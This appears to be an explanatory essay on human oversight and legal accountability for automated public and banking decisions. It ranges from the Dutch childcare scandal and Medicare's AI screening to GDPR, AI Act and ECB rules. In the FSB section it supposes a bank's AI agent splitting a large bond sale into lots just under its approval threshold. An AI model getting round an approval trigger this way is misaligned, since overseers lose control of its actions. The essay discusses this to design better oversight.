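In the Netherlands, parents pay for childcare and get part of the cost back from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority gave applications a risk score, using a model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who examined each file and made the decision. In the terms used for Northmoor Bank, the model worked at the analysis stage and a human was in the loop.

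Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official reviewing a file could see that the applicant's score was high but not why. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An official who doesn't know why a file was sent to her can't discount a bad reason for sending it, and she may well read the parents' paperwork more suspiciously than she otherwise would.

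But what happened after selection did more to ruin families than the selection itself. Suppose a family's childcare cost €15,000 a year, the benefit covered €12,000 and the parents had to pay the other €3,000. If they could document only €2,700 of their share, the authority reclaimed the entire €12,000, not an amount in proportion to the missing €300. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so an official who checked every receipt and applied the rule correctly would still have demanded €12,000.

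The model wasn't necessary for the harm. Many of the families came under suspicion because human fraud teams investigated a childcare agency and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. A parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000.

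### Child allowances that nobody has to apply for

Automated benefits can also work so well that hardly anyone notices them. When a child is born in Sweden, the hospital reports the birth to the tax agency, which keeps the population register. The social insurance agency takes the child's and parents' details from the register and starts paying child allowance the following month. Most parents never apply, and no official reviews their case. If the register doesn't hold enough information to settle a case, for instance because a parent works in another country, the family has to contact the social insurance agency, and an official handles the case.

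This system is fully automated for ordinary cases, like the online version of Robodebt. But the allowance is a flat amount that doesn't depend on income, and the register contains nearly everything the law asks about, so the system has nothing to estimate. When there is an error, a family usually doesn't get money it expects, so the parents notice within weeks and have good reason to call. The system also gives money instead of taking it back, and a parent who overlooks a letter loses nothing.

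Child allowance is about the easiest benefit to automate, so its success is little evidence that automation works for means-tested ones. Norway's housing allowance is harder because it depends on income. The agency in charge has largely automated it, using the income that employers report every month. With monthly figures like these, software could have detected that Mia earned nothing in the first half of the year. It still couldn't have determined whether an unusual payment in March was wages, a refund or a typing error.

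### Medicare's AI screen

A US programme that began in January 2026 allows requests for treatment to be approved automatically but leaves refusals to people. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, had usually paid for treatment without approving it first. In six states, doctors must now either request approval in advance for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, or face a review before Medicare pays. The government has a case for more checks. Medicare's spending on one of these services, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026).

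Six technology companies use AI to help screen the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the terms in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Software may approve a request alone, and CMS wants this to happen wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients can still appeal if Medicare doesn't pay.

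The division makes sense in principle. A person has to check refusals because wrongly refusing an injection leaves a patient in pain, while approving a useless one only wastes Medicare's money. But the companies have a financial incentive to refuse, because they receive a share of the money their reviews save Medicare. If a procedure would have cost $1,000 and the company's share is 20%, it earns $200 if it refuses and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. The agency lowers the pay of companies whose decisions are late or inaccurate, but the digital rights group EFF (2026), which obtained the programme's records through a lawsuit, found that a low score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, so the company in this example would still earn at least $180. Medicare's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New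 More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. However, companies also bear the cost of resubmissions, aren't paid for refusals that patients overturn on appeal, and can lose the contract if they are often wrong.

The early results are mixed at best. EFF's records show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Answers are supposed to take three days, but one took 83. Another company, Innovaccer, told the agency before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. This makes the AI harder to study, because a patient's chances of approval depended partly on whether the local contractor had finished its software.

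Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that the agency took corrective action against Virtix over lateness, not the accuracy of its AI. Slow answers also hurt people. CBS News describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who traveled for ten hours to get one back injection because he didn't know he needed approval.

In Texas, about 62% of requests got initial approval, and the rate rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Of every 100 requests, physicians approved 22 of the 38 that had failed at first, so they clearly weren't just confirming the initial refusals. But if more than half of those refusals were unnecessary, either the first screen was poor or the requests lacked documents that doctors supplied later. Nobody has published how many of the remaining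 16 refusals were right, so it's unclear whether the reviewers catch most of the errors or only the obvious ones.

The programme reduces treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country and found that epidural steroid injections had fallen by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the first half of 2026. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The figures also don't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all. Insurers required approval long before AI, and AcademyHealth (2026) finds that such requirements reliably reduce the use of the services they target. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*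 reports that Senate Democrats tried to end the programme in the summer but failed in a party-line vote, and that the agency still plans to add services.

### What would an official have changed?

| Scheme | What the software did | Where people stood | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online version | Calculated and issued debts | Absent from most cases | Unlawful formula, and recipients had to disprove it |
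| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Found fraud | Absent from about 20,000 false findings | Silence counted as guilt, and notices didn't arrive |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Selected files | Decided every selected case | All-or-nothing repayment, and selection by nationality |
| Swedish child allowance | Grants the benefit | Handle exceptions | No comparable failure |
| Medicare pilot | Screens requests and may approve them | Clinicians confirm refusals | Delays, and pay that depends on refusals |

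The harm had several causes, and Mia's case helps to separate them. Suppose the department's only change is that an official must approve every debt. She sees an annual figure from the employer, a calculation that follows her instructions and no reply from the recipient. Even without automation bias, she has no reason to refuse. The 2015 manual version worked much like this. The result would be different if she could phone the employer, as officers did before 2015, and learn that Mia started in January. Removing the official's approval therefore mattered much less than removing the investigation that used to come before it, and in that sense the Royal Commission was right about the human element.

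Now suppose that the department still leaves out the official but has to prove a debt before collecting it. Mia doesn't reply, and the software has only an average as evidence, so the department doesn't send her a bill. The department would miss some real overpayments, but this requirement would have prevented most of the false debts without any human review. In Michigan, it would have stopped the system from treating an unread message as evidence of fraud. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the authority could often prove that a receipt was missing and the harm came from what the rule required once that was proven.

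Changing the rule would have been the most effective remedy in the Dutch case. If parents had owed only an amount proportional to the payment they could not prove, the same model and officials would have caused far smaller losses, though foreigners would still have been treated unequally. Reviewers of individual files cannot be expected to make that correction, because they would have to refuse to apply a rule that their superiors and the courts had approved.

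Unlike the other causes, scale multiplies an error that already exists. The Australian department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times as many. At the old pace, a bad formula would have affected far fewer people before a tribunal objected. The department also had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which reduced the savings that had justified the scheme. But scale also made the error more visible, because thousands of people receiving the same absurd bill at Christmas make the news, while one benefits officer's unfair habit might go unnoticed for years.

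### Would a bank have caught it?

If Northmoor Bank's supervisor sent it an order based on a formula like Robodebt's, the error would probably be corrected within a week. Northmoor has lawyers, keeps its records for years and knows its own liquidity better than the supervisor does. Its treasurer can call an official who knows the bank. Mia had none of these advantages, and the department had left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. A reversed burden of proof is also less unfair to a bank, which has a continuing duty to report and the staff to do it.

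These protections work only against errors that hurt the bank. Northmoor's liquidity ratio fell from 140% to 108% in a quarter. Software that averaged the two figures would report 124%, so the supervisor would see nothing to worry about and Northmoor would have no reason to complain. Benefits recipients exposed Robodebt because its mistakes cost them money. In bank supervision, the most expensive mistake is often to leave a weak bank alone, and that bank won't appeal. The authority therefore has to look for such errors itself, for example by having examiners inspect a random sample of the banks that the software passed.

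The comparison also depends on the size of the firm. The small companies that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority might place under an AI first responder don't have Northmoor's legal department. A two-person brokerage that misses an automated letter is in much the same position as a former benefits recipient who has moved house. Even a large bank may hesitate to challenge a doubtful order, because it will need the same supervisor's approval for its next merger.

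The number of errors matters less in bank supervision than in benefits, because a country with 400 banks can't produce 400,000 wrong decisions a year. But a single wrong order can make depositors nervous, and if the bank then fails, a refund several years later won't revive it.

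## What does the law require of automated official decisions?

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate how involved a human must be in each case and what the person affected can demand afterwards. Few limit how often the system may be wrong.

Suppose Sara applies for housing support. A model trained on earlier claims estimates a 72% probability that she is ineligible, and the agency refuses every claim that scores above 70%. Software might send the refusal automatically, an official might sign it along with sixty others that morning, or an official might open her file, phone her landlord and then refuse. Sara gets the same letter in each case, but her legal position can differ a good deal.

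### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing support has legal effects, so the article applies if software alone makes that decision.

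An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Sara has no contract with the agency, and her consent would hardly be free when she needs the money to pay her rent. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises the decision. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act allows authorities to make decisions automatically, and that covers uncontroversial cases such as child allowance. If Sara's claim involved health data, the conditions would be stricter.

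The official who signs sixty letters doesn't necessarily take the agency outside Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that token involvement isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates such scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

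In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

Suppose a contractor calculates Sara's score, and the agency's officials refuse 990 of every 1,000 claims with scores above 70%. That looks like strong reliance, so the contractor's score would probably count as the decision, even if an official signed the refusal. The case for this would be much weaker if officials checked the claims and granted 400 of every 1,000. The court didn't set a percentage for strong reliance. It also didn't rule on agencies that calculate the score themselves, though it would be odd if an agency could avoid the ruling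 by moving the model to its own computers.

The test is how far officials rely on the model, however accurate it is. If the model were right 99% of the time, careful officials would still agree with it in about 990 cases out of 1,000, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether officials are checking its output. An agency that wants to prove real involvement needs other evidence, such as records of which files officials opened and what they found there.

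### What Sara can ask the agency to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, which rates creditworthiness. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

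The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the result and how they were used. A company can, for example, state how much different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a general description isn't enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

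Sara's agency might tell her that three changes of address in two years raised her score, and that it would have been 58% with only one. She could then point out that two of the moves were into temporary shelters. But such an explanation can mislead if the inputs usually change together. The 58% is calculated by changing only the number of moves, while someone who moved less often would probably also have had a steadier income, so the figure may not match any real person.

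This right applies only if the decision was automated. If an official really examined Sara's file, she has no right to this explanation under the GDPR and must rely on national administrative law, which usually requires an agency to give reasons. The agency may leave the score out of those reasons. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that certain AI systems played in a decision, even if a person made it.

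### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and several governments also wanted to keep the prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and clarifies only the exception for contracts, so that a lender could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

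The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have their own position. The governments' agreement therefore did not amend Article 22. The dispute over contracts matters more to banks and insurers than to Sara, whose agency would still need a law authorising the automation.

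### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

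Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each refusal. An official who monitors the system ("on the loop") could satisfy it if she can really intervene. The article doesn't limit how many files she handles in a morning. The Act covers only AI and excludes software that merely carries out rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's. The GDPR applies to both AI and rule-based software.

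Sara can't rely on Article 14 yet. Legislators adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*), postponing the high-risk duties that would have applied from August. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus On AI*), which include benefits. The omnibus also sets the date for a simpler right under Article 26(11) to know that such a system was involved, which Digital Policy Alert tracks separately.

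### Britain, Germany and Canada

Britain has kept the idea behind Article 22 but loosened the ban. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, or using personal data to predict something about a person. Sara's score is profiling, so the official with sixty letters would have some difficulty showing that her own involvement was meaningful.

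In Britain, the consequences for an agency are less serious if its human review doesn't count as meaningful. It may still automate most significant decisions as long as it tells people about them, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides a person to intervene if they ask. The stricter ban survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. An automated refusal of housing support based on an applicant's income could therefore be lawful, while a similar refusal of disability support based on health records would need a specific legal basis. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so ministers may be able to change the definition without a new act.

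Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for judgement. A parking permit that every resident can claim might qualify, but a grant for "deserving" projects couldn't.

Most German social benefits come under a separate law with a looser rule. The agency may automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, but it must consider relevant facts the claimant reports that the automated process would miss. If Sara writes on her form that she moved into a shelter, the agency breaks this rule if its software ignores that sentence and no official considers it.

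Canada starts from the likely harm. A government directive requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about each system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and the answers put the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effect of the decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
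| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high and permanent | A person |

A refusal that costs Sara one month's support might be level II. If she loses her flat because of it, level III fits better, and a person has to make the decision. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it can avoid a good deal of work by describing the harm as temporary. The rule for levels III and IV requires a person to decide but doesn't ensure that this person contributes much, and the experiments with caseworkers give some reason to doubt it.

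These tests all concern how the agency reached its decision, but Sara may have a better argument against the decision itself. If the law grants housing support to people below a certain income, the agency has to establish her income and can't refuse her because of a 72% probability that she is ineligible. Robodebt's income averages failed for much the same reason. An agency can lawfully use a score to choose which claims to check, but it can rarely use one in place of the facts on which a claim depends.

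### Is a computer's letter a decision?

Australian courts have had to consider whether an automated letter contains a decision at all. In 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt. An official had entered details into a template, and the computer generated the letter, which the official didn't read before it was sent. Pintarich paid the lump sum, but the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the remaining interest.

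In 2018 the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had reached the conclusion in it. The dissenting judge argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, because machines now do some or all of the deciding.

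Under the majority's reasoning, if software refused Sara's claim without any official thinking about it, there might be no decision for a court to overturn. Her lawyer might have to argue instead that the agency had never dealt with her claim. If the software approved the claim, the agency could later disown the approval. Australian social security law avoids most of these problems by treating the output of an authorised computer program as the decision of the senior official in charge, but no such provision applied to Pintarich's letter.

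The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language how the automation works, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted the idea and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. A narrower change, already law, requires Australian privacy policies from 10 December 2026 to state the kinds of significant decisions an organisation makes with computer programs and the kinds of personal information those programs use. Sara could learn from the policy that her agency automates refusals, but she could not learn whether her own refusal was automated.

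### A bank with a higher capital requirement

Now suppose Northmoor Bank is in the euro area and large enough for the ECB to supervise it directly. A model at the ECB estimates that Northmoor's property loans are riskier than the bank's figures suggest, and recommends raising its capital requirement by 0.75% of its risk-weighted assets. Northmoor has €20 billion of these assets, so it would need another €150 million in capital.

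Article 22 doesn't help Northmoor, because data protection law protects people, not companies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include bank supervision either. Northmoor's managers are better protected, because the ECB handles personal data when it assesses whether someone is fit to run a bank, and the data protection law for EU institutions has its own version of Article 22. The Society for Computers & Law notes that the governments also want to align that law with the changes to the GDPR.

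Northmoor relies instead on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the regulation on ECB supervision spells out. Before the ECB raises the requirement, it must send Northmoor the facts, objections and legal grounds, and the bank normally has two weeks to comment. The ECB may base its decision only on objections that the bank has had a chance to answer. If the financial system is in danger, the ECB can act first and hear the bank afterwards, so the law leaves some room for the automatic crisis measures that some economists want.

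The ECB must also give reasons for its decisions. When it requires a bank to hold extra capital, EU banking law obliges it to explain its full assessment clearly. "The model put the risk at 31%" wouldn't be enough, because Northmoor couldn't learn from it what is wrong with its loans or what it could do about them. In July 2020 the EU's General Court annulled a €4.3 million fine on the French bank Crédit Agricole because the ECB hadn't explained how it had arrived at the amount.

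Northmoor has a month to ask an internal board of review for an opinion on the decision, and about two months to challenge it in the General Court. The judges may check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether the ECB made an obvious error, but they won't set the capital requirement themselves. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had gone too far in another French bank's case by replacing the ECB's assessment of risk with its own.

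Even under this limited review, Northmoor could challenge a good deal if a model did the work. In September 2020 the General Court annulled several ECB decisions that had made French banks deduct certain payment commitments from their capital, because the ECB hadn't examined each bank's own situation closely enough. People made those decisions, but a model that applies the same add-on to every bank with a certain share of property loans would be open to the same objection, even if it were right on average.

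### Reasons written after the fact

Azzutti and Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, treat the duty to give reasons as the basis for understanding, contesting and reviewing a supervisory decision. They worry that machine learning can undermine this duty through unfairness, automation and a lack of transparency, and that a court might then find the decision unlawful. They propose sorting the ECB's tools by their purpose, the data they use, their autonomy and their opacity.

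One non-binding proposal, presented as preliminary, would set light requirements for software that collects or displays data by fixed methods. It would classify a tool as high-risk if it recommends decisions or is somewhat opaque and autonomous, and would require an impact assessment, transparency and a human in the loop. It would ban systems that their users can't meaningfully control or understand. The model in Northmoor's case recommends a measure, so a person would have to approve the result.

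Their emphasis on reasons also exposes a weakness in the existing law. An official who receives "plus 0.75%" from a model can usually find something in the bank's file that supports it. She writes two pages about property loans, and Northmoor gets a proper hearing and proper reasons, even though the number came from the model. The bank may not find out, since its right to see the file doesn't extend to confidential information, which can include the ECB's internal documents. Azzutti and Batista want traceability to be required throughout the life of an AI system. If the ECB recorded what the model recommended and what the official knew before she saw the recommendation, a court could compare the real basis for the decision with the stated one.

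The ECB's Governing Council has to adopt supervisory decisions, if only by not objecting, which seems to rule out leaving them entirely to software. The ECB may delegate some routine decisions to senior managers, but its rules on delegation don't mention machines. Germany's general bar on automating decisions that involve judgement covers any decision by an authority, so it also protects firms. BaFin, which supervises Germany's smaller banks, presumably couldn't let a model alone decide how much extra capital a bank's risks require.

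In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Before requiring one to hold more capital, the OCC must send it the proposed ratio and an explanation in writing, and the bank normally has 30 days to respond. A 1994 law also requires the agency to have an independent internal appeals process, and the OCC proposed revisions to that process in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

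### When should a bank's AI agent ask?

Supervisors are more specific about human involvement when the AI belongs to a bank. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published 12 practices for using AI responsibly. Four cover firm-wide governance, and eight cover a system's life from first idea to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

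The final version is stricter on AI agents than the draft published in June. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight is "critical" in higher-risk uses. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

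The draft's example of such a trigger, described in Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), is that an agent needs approval for transactions above a certain amount. Suppose Northmoor's agent may move up to 50 million by itself. If it has to raise 200 million quickly, it could sell bonds in five lots of 40 million without approval. It might do so simply because smaller lots often fetch better prices, with no intention of avoiding the check. The bank would also need a limit on the daily total, and perhaps one on how many times the agent may act before a person reviews its actions.

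The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This is a good reason to abandon the comparison with staff. A treasurer who has handled 50 million sensibly for three years has earned a higher limit, but an agent's equally good record may predate a change in its abilities.

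None of this is law. FSB (2026) called the June version a "menu" of practices that institutions "could apply", and the FSB has to persuade national authorities to adopt them. Officials at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, have asked for something similar. One wants people to check AI credit assessments at several points in the process, not just at the end, and another would keep "some minimum level of human on the loop" even where banks can fully automate compliance checks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*.

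### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC updated its guidance on statistical models earlier in 2026, and OCC (2026) announced that it and other agencies would ask for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners on these technologies, which it calls "super intelligence" because an executive order introduced that term for AI. The framework allows both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, as long as the person on the loop can intervene in practice.

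Examiners should focus on what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal texts. The OCC's framework sketches four tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers largely autonomous systems that can affect customers or money. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) places real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting, where a person still decides on the loan, one tier lower.

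The OCC framework is unusually specific about the human reviewer, who needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt an action. The National Law Review reports that merely clicking a button to approve won't necessarily count as meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that large numbers of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, may undermine the control. The EU guidelines on Article 22 don't mention the reviewer's workload, but an examiner using the OCC criteria could object to the official who signs sixty of Sara's letters in a morning.

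The framework formally creates no new requirements, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. But Greenberg Traurig and Jones Day advise banks to take it seriously because examiners may refer to it at their next visit.

### Stricter questions for banks than for their supervisors

These documents concern the AI that banks use. The OCC wrote that it had prepared its own framework "with the assistance of" super intelligence, but the framework's tests for reviewers apply to banks and not to the agency's staff. The contrast is easiest to see next to the rules for the ECB:

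| Question | What supervisors ask of a bank that uses AI | What binds the ECB when it raises Northmoor's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve? | Depends on consequences, autonomy and reversibility | Yes, because only its governing bodies can adopt the decision |
| What does the reviewer need? | Expertise, information, authority and time | No specific rule |
| What limits an AI agent? | Permissions, approval triggers and a way to stop it | No specific rule |
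| What does the affected party get? | Whatever existing consumer law provides | A hearing, reasons and review |
| Legal force | Guidance | Binding law |

The difference is partly reasonable. A bank's customer who loses money to a faulty payment agent gets no hearing beforehand, so the supervisor must examine the bank's controls in advance. Northmoor gets a hearing before the ECB decides and can go to court afterwards. Northmoor's rights are also enforceable, while a bank can depart from the FSB's practices if its supervisor accepts the explanation.

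But hearings and court cases don't help when the ECB's model errs in Northmoor's favour, because the bank won't appeal and the depositors who bear the risk have no right to a hearing. The OCC's questions about the reviewer's time, information and authority would also cover these errors, because they concern how the work is done, whether or not anyone complains. The law doesn't stop a supervisor from asking its own staff the same questions.

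## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A bank that wins an appeal gets the order against it overturned, but it may not learn who made the mistake, whether that person will face consequences, or whether the next bank will get the same order. These are questions of accountability, a term that politicians use loosely.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly, as a person's or organisation's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and whoever is answering to it may face consequences. By this definition, a supervisor that publishes its model's code is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular person or body can demand an answer about the code. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish, but having to explain a failure in front of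 television cameras may be punishment enough.

A central bank or supervisor answers to several groups with different concerns. Members of parliament question its leaders about policy and results, courts check whether particular decisions were lawful, and auditors examine procedures and spending. The public follows through the press and has few ways to compel an answer. At the ECB, for example, the chair of the Supervisory Board appears before the European Parliament, the EU courts review decisions, and the European Court of Auditors examines how efficiently the bank is managed. Supervisors keep secret much of what they know about individual banks, so parliament and the press may learn only the outline of a wrong order.

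### A lending freeze at Northmoor

Suppose Northmoor Bank is sound. It has 6.0 billion in easily sold assets and would lose 5.0 billion in thirty days of stress, a ratio of 120%. In March it moves many households' savings into a new type of account with a new reporting code. The code is new to the supervisor's model, which treats the savings like company deposits, which companies tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. The model estimates outflows of 6.5 billion and a ratio of 92%, below the legal minimum. Northmoor receives an order to stop new lending. Three weeks later the supervisor finds the fault and withdraws the order, but by then Northmoor has lost borrowers to its competitors and a newspaper has reported the freeze.

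When a human is in the loop, the official who signed the order can tell a court or a parliamentary committee what she read, whether she called the treasurer and why a freeze seemed right. But she can't explain how the model arrived at 92%, because other people built it.

If she was on the loop, the order went out at nine with thirty others, and she can explain only why she didn't stop it. In a fully automated pipeline, perhaps no official thought about Northmoor until the bank complained. The head of supervision, who authorised the system but had never heard of the order, then has to answer for it.

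| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The official who signs | The system, unless the official stops it | The system, within limits that officials set |
| Who can explain the order? | The official for her reasons, the designers for the 92% | The designers, and the official for not stopping it | The designers and whoever authorised the system |
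| Who can face sanctions? | The official, the designers and their superiors | The official for careless monitoring, the designers and their superiors | The designers and the leaders who adopted the system |
| What record exists? | The model's output, her notes and her signature | A log of orders and of her interventions | A log of data, model version and orders, if the designers built one |
| Who can correct the error for all similar cases? | The designers, if she reports it | The designers, if she reports it | The designers, after a complaint or an audit |

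In all three arrangements, only the designers can stop the model from misreading the new code at other banks. An attentive official may well notice the fault before they do. But if she only refuses to sign Northmoor's order and tells nobody why, the model will draft the same order for the next bank that introduces such accounts.

The authority as an institution also answers in every case, but Northmoor may still have to bear its own losses even if it proves that the order was wrong. Many countries protect bank supervisors from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith or made a serious error.

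### Too many people to blame

Large organisations had trouble with accountability long before AI, because many people contribute to each decision. Bovens says a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for what the group did, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but outsiders often can't find out who contributed what. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in 1987, nearly 200 people died, and the causes included doors that the crew had left open and faults in the ship's design. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to determine how responsible each of them was.

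Committees can also leave a responsibility gap, a decision for which no single member is responsible. If a supervisory board votes five to two for a lending freeze, each of the five can say that the freeze would have passed without her. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that, if everyone can see what the others have done, a procedure rules out such gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group in effect chooses one person to decide. So the boards that now make the most important supervisory decisions already leave gaps, and AI is not to blame for all of them.

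### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn create a different problem, in which nobody is responsible. Holding a person responsible is fair only if she had control, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so she is responsible if it works as described and causes harm. The manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as described.

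A machine that learns from its surroundings can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't choose this behaviour and couldn't have foreseen it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one can be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

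Northmoor's supervisor could make a similar but weaker case for a responsibility gap. The designers chose a reasonable method, the new code didn't exist when they trained the model, and the official couldn't see inside it. But an authority can freeze its model between updates and test each version before release, which gives the designers more control than Matthias's manufacturer had over a lift that keeps learning while people use it.

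Philosophers still disagree about the gap in responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of views, from "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on any proposed solution, and warns that keeping control over a machine's operations can reduce the benefits of automating them.

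### Can the leaders answer for it?

A common reply to Matthias is that responsibility begins earlier, with the decision to use the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares that decision to a man's choice to drive when he knows he might have an epileptic seizure. If he has one and injures a cyclist, most people would hold him responsible, even though he could not control the car at that moment, because he chose to drive despite the risk. His responsibility depends on whether he caused the harm, made his own decision, and knew or should have known what might happen.

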